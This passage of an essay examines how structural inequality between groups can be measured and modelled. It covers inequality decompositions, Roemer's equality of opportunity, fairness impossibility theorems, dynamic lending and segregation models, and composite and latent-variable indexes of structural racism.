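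The number of groups also matters. Kanbur (2003), in *The Policy Significance of Inequality Decompositions*, notes that dividing groups into smaller ones by itself raises the between-group part of inequality. If each person is a separate group, all inequality is between groups. Figures for smaller groups are also less reliable. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* found that standard fairness audits often report violations that are essentially noise in small groups, such as older women of one ethnicity.

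Kanbur reports that when analysts split income inequality by race or sex, the between-group part is usually less than 15 per cent of the total. Some people conclude that governments should concentrate on inequality within groups, and a machine told to minimise total inequality might concentrate there too. Kanbur objects that people may find a gap due only to race abominable however little it adds to the total. The percentage also doesn't show what it would cost to close the gap or which policy would close it.

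The share of inequality between groups is also a poor measure of progress. In Shifa and Ranchhod's worked example, the share of South African inequality between racial groups fell from 34 per cent in 2008 to 25 per cent in 2015. But their figures imply that the average white income was about six times the average black African income in both years. Much of the fall came from a steep rise in measured inequality among white people, which had a large margin of error. A machine rewarded for lowering the percentage could succeed by making some white people much richer than others.

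Once the groups are chosen, an analyst can still measure the inequality between them in several ways. Jayadev and Reddy (2010), in *Inequalities between Groups*, imagine 25 black and 25 white people on a ladder of fifty incomes. If the races alternate all the way up, with a white person at the top, a white person ranks above a black person in 325 of the 625 possible pairings, or 52 per cent. If white people fill the whole top half, they rank higher in all 625. This share depends only on people's order, so it would stay the same if every income in the top half doubled, whereas the between-group part of the Theil index would rise. A designer might prefer the ranking measure for differences in status and the Theil index for differences in what people can buy.

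### Roemer's line between circumstances and effort

Sowell's readers would point out that a gap between groups might reflect people's own choices. To separate the effects of choices from those of circumstances, the economist Roemer (2002) writes a person's outcome as u(C, e, φ), where C is circumstances, e is effort and φ is the policy in force. Circumstances are things people are not responsible for, such as their race or their parents' education. People with the same circumstances form a type. Roemer sees nothing morally bad in inequality that comes from different effort, but wants policy to remove inequality that comes from circumstances.

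The difficulty is that circumstances affect effort. Suppose that the children of graduates typically study for fifteen hours a week, while the children of parents who left school early typically study for eight, perhaps because they share a bedroom or have a job. Roemer compares each child only with others of the same type. He treats children at the midpoint of each type as having made an equal effort, even though their hours differ. *Epistemological issues in the theory of Equality of Opportunity* justifies this on the grounds that how effort is spread within a type is itself a circumstance, and nobody is responsible for belonging to a type in which most people do less.

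*How to equalize opportunities* (Roemer, 2009) defines opportunity as equal when every type has exactly the same distribution of outcomes. If the side of the river is the only circumstance, the mixed town passes this test because each bank has one income of 10 and one of 30, but the divided town fails it.

Now suppose an analyst learns that both people on 30 in the mixed town have parents who finished school, while both people on 10 do not. If parental education counts as a circumstance, the mixed town fails as well. No one's income has changed, but the analyst has changed what people are held responsible for. Someone who thought people were responsible for nothing would count everything as a circumstance, and equal opportunity would then mean equal outcomes. Roemer notes that, in practice, finite data usually force an analyst to choose a few circumstances with a few values each, so a circumstance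 may be missing from an estimate only because a survey didn't ask about it.

The theory is less helpful for individual decisions. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) describes an "apples and oranges" problem that comes from comparing people only within their types. An employer with one vacancy might have two applicants, each better than 90 per cent of their own type, and still not know which of them would do the job better. For a whole society, Roemer's test comes closer to measuring structural inequality than the Gini does, because it measures advantages that people did not choose. But it doesn't show whether institutions keep producing those advantages. The result would be the same whether a flood had ruined the south bank last week or zoning had kept it poor for a century.

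### Fairness criteria and two impossibility theorems

Most fairness criteria in machine learning apply to a single decision, such as whether to flag a defendant as high-risk. Each requires some rate to be the same in every group. In the table, D = 1 means the program flags someone, Y = 1 means the person later reoffends, and S is the person's risk score.

| Criterion | What has to be equal across groups | Formula |
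|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of people flagged | P(D=1) |
| Equal opportunity | Share of reoffenders flagged | P(D=1 given Y=1) |
| Error rate balance, or equalised odds | Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged, and share of reoffenders missed | P(D=1 given Y=0) and P(D=0 given Y=1) |
| Predictive parity | Share of flagged people who reoffend | P(Y=1 given D=1) |
| Calibration | Share who reoffend at each score | P(Y=1 given S=s) |

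These criteria contain moral assumptions. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) shows that equalised odds is a form of equality of opportunity if everyone with the same actual outcome is equally accountable for it. On that assumption, which Roemer would probably reject, a reoffender who left prison with no home and no job is as accountable as one who had both.

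In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the COMPAS risk program wrongly flagged black defendants at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, which makes the program, replied that a high-risk score was equally predictive for both groups. Both claims were correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* observes that the principle of treating like cases alike supports either side, because "like cases" could mean people who behave the same or people with the same score.

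Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides were asking for things that no imperfect program could provide together. Her equation is

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

The base rate p is the proportion of a group who reoffend. PPV is the proportion of flagged people who reoffend, FNR is the proportion of reoffenders whom the program does not flag, and FPR is the proportion of non-reoffenders whom it flags.

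Suppose a program has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.8 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people. In one group, half the members reoffend. The program correctly flags 400 of those 500 people. Because reoffenders must make up 80 per cent of the people it flags, it also flags 100 of the 500 who do not reoffend, or 20 per cent. In the other group, 20 per cent reoffend. The program correctly flags 160 of those 200 people and wrongly flags 40 of the remaining 800, or 5 per cent. People who do not reoffend are therefore four times as likely to be flagged if they belong to the first group, although a flag is equally strong evidence of reoffending in both groups. In the Florida data that Chouldechova used, the base rates were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. With the same PPV and FNR, the false positive rates would have to be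 about 21 and 13 per cent.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that estimate probabilities. They asked for calibration within each group, for reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups, and for non-reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups. The core of the argument is short. Call the average score of reoffenders m₁ and that of non-reoffenders m₀. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so p·m₁ + (1−p)·m₀ = p, which rearranges to

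m₀ = (1 − m₁) × p/(1−p)

If two groups have different base rates but share the same m₁ and m₀, this can hold for both only when m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0, which means the program predicts perfectly. All three conditions can therefore be met together only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that meeting the conditions approximately requires coming close to one of those two cases. The theorem applies to both human judges and computers.

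People disagree about what these theorems mean for fairness. The philosopher Brian Hedden holds that calibration is the only statistical criterion necessary for fairness. If he is right, the theorems pose no dilemma. Hu replied that unless a score is perfectly accurate, one calibrated for black and white defendants will be miscalibrated for some other group they belong to. Green and Hu had argued earlier that a conflict between statistics does not prove that fairness itself is impossible.

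For structural inequality, the most important term in Chouldechova's equation is p, the base rate. She describes it as a constraint over which the designers of such programs have no direct control. A government has some control over it, and Green's proposals on schooling and housing rely on that. If the base rate in the high-rate group fell from 50 to 20 per cent, the same program would wrongly flag 5 per cent of non-reoffenders in both groups and the conflict would disappear. The theorems prove that adjusting the score cannot repair a difference in base rates, but they do not rule out reducing the difference itself.

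### Closing a gap by making people worse off

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, point out that the standard group criteria all have the form M(a) = M(b), where M is some measure of how a group fares. The equation can hold even when both groups fare badly. In the example above, a court could equalise the false positive rates by wrongly flagging 160 of the 800 non-reoffenders in the low-rate group instead of 40. This levelling down would help nobody in the other group.

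The divided town shows the same problem with incomes. Suppose a planner has four options. The last two columns give the income that Atkinson's imaginary judge would consider equivalent to each result.

| Plan | South bank | North bank | Gap | Judge's figure, ε = 1 | Judge's figure, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 each | 30 each | 20 | 17.3 | 15.0 |
| Destroy 20 of each northern income | 10 each | 10 each | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
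| Take 10 from each northerner and deliver 8 to each southerner | 18 each | 20 each | 2 | 19.0 | 18.9 |
| Raise every income by 20 per cent | 12 each | 36 each | 24 | 20.8 | 18.0 |

A planner that minimises the gap will choose to destroy northern incomes. So will one that minimises the Gini, the Theil or even Atkinson's index, because all of them are zero when everyone has 10. Some egalitarians would accept part of this. According to Hertweck and colleagues, Cohen and Temkin defend equality as the best description of justice, even when it requires levelling down, before any compromise with other values. But few people would want a machine to pursue equality without such a compromise.

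Priority weights are one repair. The planner maximises the judge's equivalent income instead of minimising the index, so every gain counts but gains to the poor count more. It then never destroys income unless someone else gains. At ε = 1 it raises all incomes by 20 per cent, although this widens the gap, and at ε = 2 it chooses the leaky transfer. The choice between those plans depends on a value judgement expressed as a single number, ε, and the person who sets it may not realise how much it affects the result.

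Another repair is to add a floor, so that the planner minimises the gap but may not leave anyone below a chosen income. The result depends on where the floor is set. A floor of 15 rules out everything except the transfer, but a floor of 10 still lets the planner destroy northern incomes. Hertweck and colleagues use an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt to show why a floor can matter more than equality. Ten people each need five units of medicine to survive, and there are forty units. If the medicine is shared equally, everyone gets four units and all ten die, but giving five units each to eight people could save those eight.

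Priority weights and floors for individuals also have a drawback. They obey anonymity, so without a gap term they rate the divided town and the mixed town as equally good. One way around this is the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, under which society should do as much as possible for its least advantaged group. The worse-off bank has an average income of 10 in the divided town and 20 in the mixed town, so a planner following this rule would prefer the mixed town, and it would gain nothing by destroying northern incomes. But it would overlook poor people in groups that do well on average, and somebody would again have to choose the groups.

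Hertweck and colleagues observe that equality or a minimum can be checked from the actual distribution alone, while a rule that maximises the lowest position can be judged only by comparing that distribution with the alternatives. A city could learn from its tax records whether every household had an income of at least 15. To learn whether it had done as much as possible for its poorest district, it would need to know what would have happened under plans it never tried.

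## Mathematical models of inequality that persists under equal treatment

Models of inequality over time can show whether a gap will last, which the indices in the previous section cannot do because they describe a single year. Researchers specify how people's circumstances change from one period to the next, assume that institutions treat everyone alike from now on, and calculate what happens to the gap. This approach suggests the most promising formal definition so far: a gap between groups is structural if equal treatment from now on would not close it.

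In the simplest case, the gap in each period is a fixed multiple of the gap before it:

gₜ₊₁ = m × gₜ

If m is 0.5, a gap of 8 shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. If m is 1, the gap never changes, and if m is more than 1, it grows. The gap is structural if m is at least 1 while institutions treat everyone alike.

This definition doesn't require identifying a culprit or a past wrong, so it could cover Sandy's case. It is also purely descriptive, so even Hayek could have accepted it.

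This definition is too broad, though. Monks who take a vow of poverty earn less than bankers, and equal treatment will never close that gap. An analyst also has to show that institutions or social ties, rather than differences in what people want or are able to do, keep the gap open. A modeller can rule out such differences by giving both groups the same wants and abilities, but an analyst studying a real city needs evidence to rule them out.

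### Loans that widen a gap

Zhang and Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, modelled a lender and two groups of applicants, one of them better off. Each applicant has some chance π of repaying on time. The lender approves everyone whose π is at or above a threshold β, which is the same for both groups because American law bars mortgage lenders from setting different rules by race or sex. Then π changes:

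- After an on-time payment, an approved borrower's π rises by k.
- After a late payment, it falls by c × k.
- A refused applicant's π stays the same.

The gain k represents the credit record and wealth that people build by owning a home. The penalty c is the harm from a late payment, expressed as a multiple of k. Since π is a probability, it stays between 0 and 1.

An approved borrower's π therefore changes, on average, by k[π − c(1 − π)] per step. Suppose k is 0.05 and c is 2. A borrower with a repayment chance of 0.9 gains 0.035 on average, and one with a chance of 0.7 gains 0.005, so the gap between them grows by 0.03. With a milder penalty of c = 1, they gain 0.04 and 0.02, so the gap still grows, but by only 0.02. The multiplier m is 1 + k(1 + c), which is 1.15 when c = 2 and 1.10 when c = 1. Even with no penalty, it would be 1.05, because the more reliable borrower collects the gain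 more often.

If three conditions hold, the lender cannot prevent this by moving a common threshold. First, at every level of π, the share of the better-off group below that level is no larger than the other group's share. Second, nobody's π is so close to 0 or 1 that the limits matter. Third, the lender approves only people who can expect to gain from a loan, which at c = 2 means people with a repayment chance of at least two-thirds. The better-off group's average then rises by at least as much as the other group's, wherever the threshold is.

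Zhang and Hosoi's formal statement omits the third condition, but the result fails without it. Suppose c is 2, the threshold is 0.5, everyone in the better-off group has a chance of 0.55 and everyone in the other group has 0.45. The lender approves the whole first group, whose members lose 0.0175 each on average, and refuses the whole second group. The gap narrows only because the loans hurt the people who got them. The paper's abstract allows for such cases by making an exception for thresholds worse than the best available one.

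Without outside help, every borrower eventually ends up either certain to repay or stuck below the threshold. This trap depends partly on the assumption that refused applicants never change. In the example with c = 2, a threshold of 0.8 would exclude the borrower at 0.7, and the gap would grow by 0.035 a step. If refused applicants could improve by more than 0.035 a step on their own, perhaps by saving while they rented, the gap would shrink.

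### Three policies compared

Zhang and Hosoi compared three policies. The first changes only the approval thresholds, which may differ between groups. The second lowers the penalty c for everybody. The third uses the same resources to lower it only for the worse-off group, whose penalty therefore falls twice as far. The second and third policies may also adjust the thresholds. The table applies a simple version of each policy to the two borrowers above, one from each group, starting from c = 2.

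| Policy | Borrower on 0.9 | Borrower on 0.7 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | +0.035 | +0.005 | Widens by 0.030 |
| Thresholds only: refuse the borrower on 0.9 | 0 | +0.005 | Narrows by 0.005 |
| Halve the penalty for both | +0.040 | +0.020 | Widens by 0.020 |
| Abolish the penalty for the borrower on 0.7 | +0.035 | +0.035 | Stays the same |

Only the first policy narrows the gap immediately, and it does so by levelling down. Even abolishing the worse-off borrower's penalty only keeps the gap constant. A lower penalty helps more in the long run, because more borrowers reach the upper limit of 1, where those already ahead cannot extend their lead.

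Zhang and Hosoi scored each policy on the gap between the groups and the change in each group's average, with a weight α that determines how much the gap counts. In simulations of 1,000 people over 20 steps, changing thresholds alone tended to do best when the score mostly reflected the gap (α = 0.8). Helping only the worse-off group more often did best when the score mostly reflected the averages (α = 0.2). A policymaker can shrink the gap just by refusing loans to the better-off, but raising the averages requires real gains, and the worse-off group often has the most room for them.

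The printed scoring formula puts each group's change inside absolute-value bars, so a loss scores the same as a gain of equal size. This is probably a slip, because the surrounding text makes clear that the policymaker wants gains. A human reader will correct for it, but a machine given the printed formula would count losses as gains.

### The same model with mortgage data

Zhang and Hosoi then ran the model on mortgage applicants in Massachusetts. No public dataset listed both race and late payments, so they estimated the risk of a late payment from 8,867 loans in the records of Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from lenders. They then applied the estimate to the 2021 applicants in federal records, which list race. The estimate used four features found in both datasets, such as the size of the loan and the borrower's debts relative to income. White applicants were ahead of black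 applicants all along the scale, as the theorem requires.

When the penalty c was below 1, both groups ended up certain to repay without any intervention. When c was 2, even the best threshold left the average repayment chance at about 0.94 for white applicants and 0.90 for black applicants after 25 steps. Whether the same starting gap is structural therefore depends on the penalty. The gap can also widen for years before it closes, so a definition based on persistence must specify a time period.

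The simulation shows what would follow from each value of c but does not estimate the value for mortgages. Zhang and Hosoi acknowledge that mortgage lenders tend to be lenient about one late payment and that, unlike people in the model, real borrowers do not reapply in every period. Their risk estimate was also weak because it had to leave out credit scores. In a simple regression, the shared features explained about 2 per cent of the variation in late payment, compared with 7 per cent once credit scores were added. People too poor to apply for a mortgage are missing from the data, so the real gap in risk is probably larger.

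They suggest that the model may fit renters better, since a single missed rent payment is much more likely to lead to an eviction filing. Lowering c could mean giving someone in Sandy's position more time to catch up on rent before a landlord can go to court. Building cheaper flats would instead raise everyone's chance of paying on time from the start.

### Segregation without discrimination

The gap in the lending model persists because of a rule about money, but Samuel Bowles, Glenn Loury and Rajiv Sethi showed in *Group Inequality* (2014) that a gap can also persist because of who knows whom. As Science News' *Separate Is Never Equal* explains, they imagined that discrimination between two groups had ended, so that people with equal skills earned equal wages, and asked what would happen over many generations. They assumed both groups had the same spread of ability.

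Young people in the model decide whether to acquire a skill, and it costs them less if more of the adults they know already have it. Skilled adults might help with homework, explain how to apply to a college or mention a vacancy. Economists call such benefits spillovers. If s is the skilled share of a person's own group and s̄ is the skilled share of the whole population, the skilled share of the people they know is

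σ = ηs + (1 − η)s̄

Here η measures segregation. At η = 1, people know only members of their own group, and at η = 0, group membership makes no difference to whom they know.

A simplified example shows how this can trap a group. Suppose that 80 per cent of young people acquire the skill if more than half the adults they know have it, and 20 per cent acquire it if not. A disadvantaged group makes up a quarter of the population. Because of past discrimination, 20 per cent of its adults are skilled, compared with 80 per cent of everyone else, so 65 per cent of the whole population is skilled. If η is 0.5, a young person in the disadvantaged group finds that 42.5 per cent of the adults they know are skilled. That is less than half, so only 20 per cent of the group's new generation acquires the skill. The same happens in each later generation, so the gap never closes, even though nobody discriminates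 or lacks ability.

If η falls to 0.3, the figure becomes 51.5 per cent. The disadvantaged group's skilled share then jumps to 80 per cent in a single generation and stays there. The tipping point is at η = 1/3, so a programme that reduced segregation from 0.5 to 0.35 would have no visible effect on the gap, and an evaluator might reasonably but wrongly conclude that integration does not work.

The outcome also depends on the disadvantaged group's share of the population. If that share were three-quarters, only 35 per cent of all adults would be skilled. Reducing η below a third would again produce equality, but this time by lowering the skilled share of the advantaged group to 20 per cent. In a 2006 working paper that preceded *Group Inequality*, Bowles and Sethi found that group inequality cannot last above a threshold level of integration, and that this threshold varies irregularly with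 the disadvantaged group's share of the population. In the simplified example, ending inequality requires the most integration when the two groups are equal in size.

In the published model, the extra pay for skilled work also falls as more people acquire the skill. This means that equality can be unstable. If one group in a highly segregated society gets slightly ahead, its additional skilled workers lower this extra pay for everyone but make learning easier mainly for their own group's children, so the small lead grows. Science News reports that segregation alone can create large inequalities between groups, even without a history of discrimination.

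Loury concluded in a separate conference paper that the effects of past discrimination can last indefinitely unless somebody intervenes with the aim of racial equality. The mathematics supports the claim that these effects can persist in any society where segregation and spillovers are strong enough. It doesn't show that the intervention must refer to race, since a change in zoning or school catchment areas could also reduce η. It also doesn't show that any actual society is past the tipping point, which depends on how strong the spillovers are there.

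### Dismantling as a change in the process

These models suggest defining the "dismantling" of structural inequality as changing the process so that equality becomes stable. Equality is stable if a small gap between groups shrinks by itself, which happens when m is less than 1.

This is different from closing a gap. Take two borrowers in the lending model, with k = 0.05 and c = 2, whose repayment chances are 0.70 and 0.71. The gap is small, perhaps because a grant has just helped one of them catch up. With m at 1.15, it will, on average, quadruple in ten steps if both keep their loans and neither reaches the upper limit. If a rule change lowered m to 0.8, a gap of 0.2 would shrink to about 0.02 over the same period without any grant. Someone who looked only at the current gap would prefer the first situation.

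A stable process also weakens Nozick's objection that a government can maintain a pattern only by constantly interfering with what people do. If m is below 1, small inequalities from voluntary exchanges fade without repeated redistribution. Nozick could still object to the measures that lowered m, especially if they restricted where people may live or whom they may hire.

An objective based on m would need a second requirement about how well people live, because equality can be stable even when few people are skilled. In the simplified example with the large disadvantaged group, it was stable with 20 per cent of everyone skilled. The objective would also be hard to check, because m describes what would happen without further intervention, and governments rarely stop intervening.

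### Differences within a group

Two-group models treat all members of a group alike, although a black woman in a wealthy suburb and one in a neglected district face different obstacles. Tang and colleagues argue that researchers should measure those obstacles directly. They compared black women's incomes across California using census data from 2023 and found a median of $38,000 a year in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle ones and $18,800 in the most deprived.

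Race and sex cannot explain a twofold difference among people of the same race and sex. But these figures don't prove that deprived areas make people poor, because women with higher incomes can afford to move out and the deprivation index reflects how poor the residents are.

Tang and colleagues also showed that a fairness rule can hide racial gaps within areas. They trained a program to predict income and then forced it to predict high incomes at nearly equal rates for black, white and Asian people. This cut the largest racial gap in its predictions from about 13 percentage points to 1 across the state, but a gap of 11 points remained in the most deprived areas.

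Tang and colleagues' main theorem concerns a college that reserves places for a minority. Applicants come from a rich region and a poor one. The minority is concentrated in the poor region because of past injustice, but within each region race makes no difference to how well prepared applicants are. The model deliberately leaves out discrimination inside schools. They asked when a majority applicant from the poor region would need a higher score than a minority applicant from the rich region.

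Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places, and 250 of them belong to the minority. The college gives the minority 50 places, twice its proportional share, so it admits 20 per cent of minority applicants and 6.7 per cent of the others. If it applies these rates within each region, a minority applicant from the rich region has to be in the top 20 per cent there, which takes a score of, say, 80. A majority applicant from the poor region has to be in the top 6.7 per cent there. If schools in the poor region are so bad that only 5 per cent of applicants score above 80, this applicant can get in with less than 80. If the schools improve and 10 per cent score above 80, the applicant needs more than 80, a higher score than the college requires of someone of another race who grew up with better schools.

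In general, the college can avoid this result only if there is some score that rich-region applicants are at least R times as likely to reach as poor-region applicants. R is 3 in this example and rises with the size of the quota, so a larger quota makes the harm more likely. Tang and colleagues call the result a paradox because the quota becomes more likely to cause this harm as the regions become more equal.

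The algebra is correct, but the paradox depends on two choices. First, the college admits the same proportion of each racial group from both regions, a condition that the proof uses but the paper does not list among its assumptions. If the college instead set one pass mark for each racial group, any quota above the proportional share would require majority applicants from the poor region to score higher than minority applicants from the rich region, however unequal the regions were. Second, the paper measures harm by the score an applicant needs. In the example, majority applicants from the poor region have the same 6.7 per cent chance of admission before and after their schools improve. The theorem still supports a more modest conclusion, that a remedy based only on race can overlook people who suffer from the same bad schools.

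The US Supreme Court ruled out strict racial quotas in 1978, so Tang and colleagues also analysed two other kinds of admission plan. One gave extra weight to minority applicants, a practice the court effectively ended in 2023. It helped minority applicants from the rich region more than those from the poor one, at least when places were scarce and scores followed a particular distribution. The other plan admitted the top students from every area, as Texas does with the top 10 per cent of each high school class, and it moved places from the rich region to the poor one regardless of race.

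Their last case uses data on about 54,000 breast-cancer screenings between 2012 and 2022 at OSF HealthCare, an American hospital group. White women in poor areas had their first screening more than three years later, on average, than white women in rich areas, although OSF applied the same guideline everywhere. To estimate the effect of this delay, they simulated 100,000 people in each region, used national cancer rates to decide who would develop the disease and when, and allocated 10,000 screenings. They counted a success when a person's first screening came no later than the start of the cancer. Giving all the screenings to the poor region at its usual ages produced about 1,367 successes. Using the rich region's ages instead produced about 1,461, or 7 per cent more.

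The simulation was bound to show some improvement, since earlier screenings are more likely to come before a cancer starts. It gives a rough idea of the size of that improvement but doesn't show what would get women screened earlier. Better buses, evening appointments and reminders might have different effects. Tang and colleagues explicitly decline to draw causal conclusions from the simulation.

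### Letting an optimiser choose

Once a model predicts the effect of each possible action, a computer can search for the set of actions that reduces a gap most. Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality*, did this for 490 public schools in New York City. They assumed a budget for calculus teachers at 100 of the schools. The outcome was the share of students who take college entrance exams, which was about 25 per cent for black, Hispanic and Native American students and 40 per cent for Asian students. In the model, students could take classes at nearby schools, so a new teacher at one school could affect several others.

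Their method avoids Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection to imagining the same person with a different race. It uses race only to sort real students into groups, and predicts how each group would respond to a new teacher. The disparity score in the table is the sum of the differences in exam-taking between each pair of the seven racial groups.

| How the computer chose 100 schools | Disparity score | Exam-taking, all students | Exam-taking, students of two or more races |
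|---|---|---|---|
| No schools funded | 1.429 | – | – |
| Minimise disparity | 1.386 | +0.66% | −1.35% |
| Minimise disparity without lowering any group's rate | 1.394 | +0.85% | 0 |
| Maximise exam-taking | 1.435 | +0.97% | +0.47% |

The plan that maximised exam-taking made the groups slightly less equal. The plan that minimised disparity lowered one group's rate, but adding one constraint prevented this drop with little loss of equality. In the model, a calculus teacher can reduce exam-taking, which may seem odd. Bynum and colleagues note that explaining this effect would require a full analysis of how well the model fits, so it may come from the fitted equations rather than from the schools.

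The best plan reduced the disparity score by only 3 per cent, which suggests that even a perfect optimiser can do little if none of the permitted actions affects the main causes. The objective also covered only a single year, so a plan that minimised disparity in 2018 might leave the multiplier m unchanged.

### The modeller's choices

A critic could object that the modeller decides the answer by choosing the model's boundary, groups and parameters, and there is good evidence that these choices matter. Zhang and Hosoi report that Williams and Kolter used a slightly different rule for how loans change borrowers and got a more hopeful result: fairness constraints on the lender can sometimes make the groups converge. When Bynum and colleagues divided students by sex as well as race, the set of schools selected by the computer changed noticeably.

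The choice of what to equalise matters as much. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) estimates how far different interventions would shrink racial gaps, using data on Americans followed since 1979. Equalising families' economic position in childhood would reduce the wage gap by 26 per cent, and equalising years of education would reduce it by 27 per cent. For the incarceration gap, the figures are 45 and 13 per cent. Equalising education only among people from similarly placed families would reduce the remaining incarceration gap by 2 per cent. A machine told to find the cause of "the racial gap" could therefore give different answers depending on which gap it measures and how it equalises education.

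Sensitivity tests can answer part of the objection. An analyst changes one assumption at a time and records whether the conclusion changes. In the lending example, the gap between the borrowers at 0.9 and 0.7 widens at first for every penalty c from zero upwards, so predicting this doesn't require the exact value of c. Whether the gap eventually closes does depend on c, and on whether refused applicants can recover, so researchers know to measure those two things. Tang and colleagues propose similar checks for measures based on areas, in which analysts recompute the measures with larger and smaller areas and with different boundaries, and confirm that the main conclusions hold. They also warn that officials with influence over boundaries could redraw them to change the figures.

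Bynum and colleagues left a rigorous sensitivity analysis of their schools model to later work, so their list of 100 schools is a demonstration, not advice for a city. Such tests can also cover only the alternatives that somebody has thought to include. Zhang and Hosoi mention reorganising debt markets altogether, but concede that such changes are currently difficult to model. No setting of k, c or β corresponds to a city where people don't need a mortgage to have a secure home. If the schools best for racial equality differ from those best for equality by race and sex together, a test can reveal the conflict, but the city still has to decide which groups to compare.

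## Measuring structural inequality in real populations

The multiplier m describes what would happen to a gap if institutions treated everyone alike from now on, and no statistics office publishes it. Public health researchers studying why some Americans die younger than others have instead used published figures to build many numerical measures of "structural racism", their usual name for structural inequality between racial groups. *Study designs, measures and indexes used in studying the structural racism*, a review of research from 2000 to 2022, counted 73 indexes in 37 studies. Its list includes a depression questionnaire and a statistic for comparing models, so fewer than 73 of them measure structural racism.

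A computer could calculate many of these measures today from public files, but it is less clear that they all measure the same thing, or that they measure structural inequality. Dean and Thorpe (2022), in *What Structural Racism Is (or Is Not) and How to Measure It*, found that definitions and measures in the field both vary widely. They favour defining structural racism as the totality of ways in which institutions interact to disadvantage a racial group. Under that definition, residential segregation, the most common measure, is not a sufficient measure on its own because it covers only one institution.

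### Adding up a composite index

The simplest way to cover several institutions is to add up a score for each. *State Racism Index and physical function* describes an index from 0 to 100 that averages five domain scores for each American state. Dyer, Alcusky and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring The Enduring Imprint Of Structural Racism On American Neighborhoods*, built a much more detailed one, the Structural Racism Effect Index, for 71,917 census tracts (areas of about 4,000 people). It covers nine domains: built environment, criminal justice, education, employment, housing, income and poverty, social cohesion, transport, and wealth. They standardised 42 variables, added them up within each domain and standardised the sums, then added the nine domain scores and standardised the total.

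Standardising a variable means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how much places differ. A simple index might add two standardised variables, the eviction rate and the unemployment rate. If eviction rates average 3 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.5, a tract with a rate of 8 per cent scores 2. If unemployment averages 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 2, and the same tract has 6 per cent, it scores 0.5. The tract's total is 2.5, and it would stay the same if evictions fell to 5.5 per cent while unemployment rose to 8 per cent. The formula treats 2.5 percentage points of eviction as equal to 2 points of unemployment because of how much tracts differ on each variable, not because anyone decided that this was a fair exchange.

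Dyer and colleagues weighted the nine domains equally and called this choice arbitrary, adding that researchers have no agreed way to choose weights. Under equal weighting, a change in one jail rate will usually move the total more than a similar change in one measure of wealth, because the criminal justice domain contains three variables and the wealth domain contains six. Researchers also have to decide whether a high value of each variable is good or bad. The transport domain includes the share of people who walk to work, and a high share might mean that residents can't afford cars or that they live beside their offices.

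Another problem, which matters only to someone who wants to use the index as a target, is that its average is always zero. If every tract's eviction rate halved and a statistician recalculated the scores, the average and standard deviation of the rates would also halve, so no tract's eviction score would change. A machine told to bring the national average below zero could never succeed, however much life improved. An easy fix is to keep using the averages and standard deviations of a fixed starting year. But a user who downloads each year's new scores and compares them may not notice that the recalculation hides overall progress.

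### Estimating a hidden quantity

Latent-variable models take the weights from the data instead. They assume that a quantity nobody can observe, F, lies behind several indicators that people can observe:

xᵢ = λᵢF + eᵢ

Here xᵢ is a standardised indicator, such as the gap in schooling between black and white residents. The loading λᵢ is how closely the indicator follows F, and eᵢ is everything else that affects it. If the eᵢ terms are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two indicators is the product of their loadings, so an analyst can calculate the loadings from the correlations. Suppose that across many cities the schooling gap correlates at 0.56 with the income gap and 0.48 with segregation, and the income gap correlates at 0.42 with segregation. The square of the schooling loading is then 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.7 for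 income and 0.6 for segregation. The best estimate of F gives the schooling gap more than twice the weight of segregation.

Brown, Kamis and Homan (2022), in *Empirical evidence on structural racism as a driver of racial inequities*, used this method on 37 states, leaving out the 13 with too few black residents for reliable figures. Their seven indicators were black-white ratios for college degrees, poverty, home ownership, unemployment, voting and imprisonment, plus an index of segregation. A model with a single hidden factor fitted only moderately well until they allowed the unexplained parts of imprisonment and unemployment to be correlated, and likewise those of voting and home ownership. It then fitted well. Thirty-seven states is a small sample for estimating the final model's sixteen unknown quantities, but Brown and colleagues got similar results without the added correlations.

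They also tried standardising the seven indicators and adding them up. They preferred the latent scale partly because it explained 24 per cent more of the variation in the ratio of black to white COVID-19 death rates. That is a good reason to use the scale for predicting deaths, but a weaker reason to think it measures structure better, since anything else that affects that ratio could also favour one scale over the other.

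Siegel, Rieders and colleagues (2023), in *Using a Latent Variable Method to Develop a Composite, Multidimensional Measure*, applied the method to 776 American cities. They started with fourteen candidate indicators in five domains, fitted a model to each of the 4,725 combinations that included at least one indicator from each domain, and kept the model that fitted best. It has six indicators: segregation and black-white ratios for schooling, managerial jobs, poverty, income and jailing. Its fit statistics are excellent, but searching for the set that best fits a single factor tends to select indicators that correlate with one another. The good fit is therefore weak evidence that structural racism in cities is a single quantity.

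The weights in a factor model reflect agreement among the indicators, not how much each one matters to people. In Siegel and colleagues' data, for example, the jailing rate in Oak Harbor, Washington, was fourteen times as high for black residents as for white ones. Yet the city has one of the 25 lowest scores for structural racism, because its residents are fairly equal in income, poverty and schooling. Someone who thinks jail is the worst thing a city can do to a person would reject that ranking, and no fit statistic could settle the disagreement.

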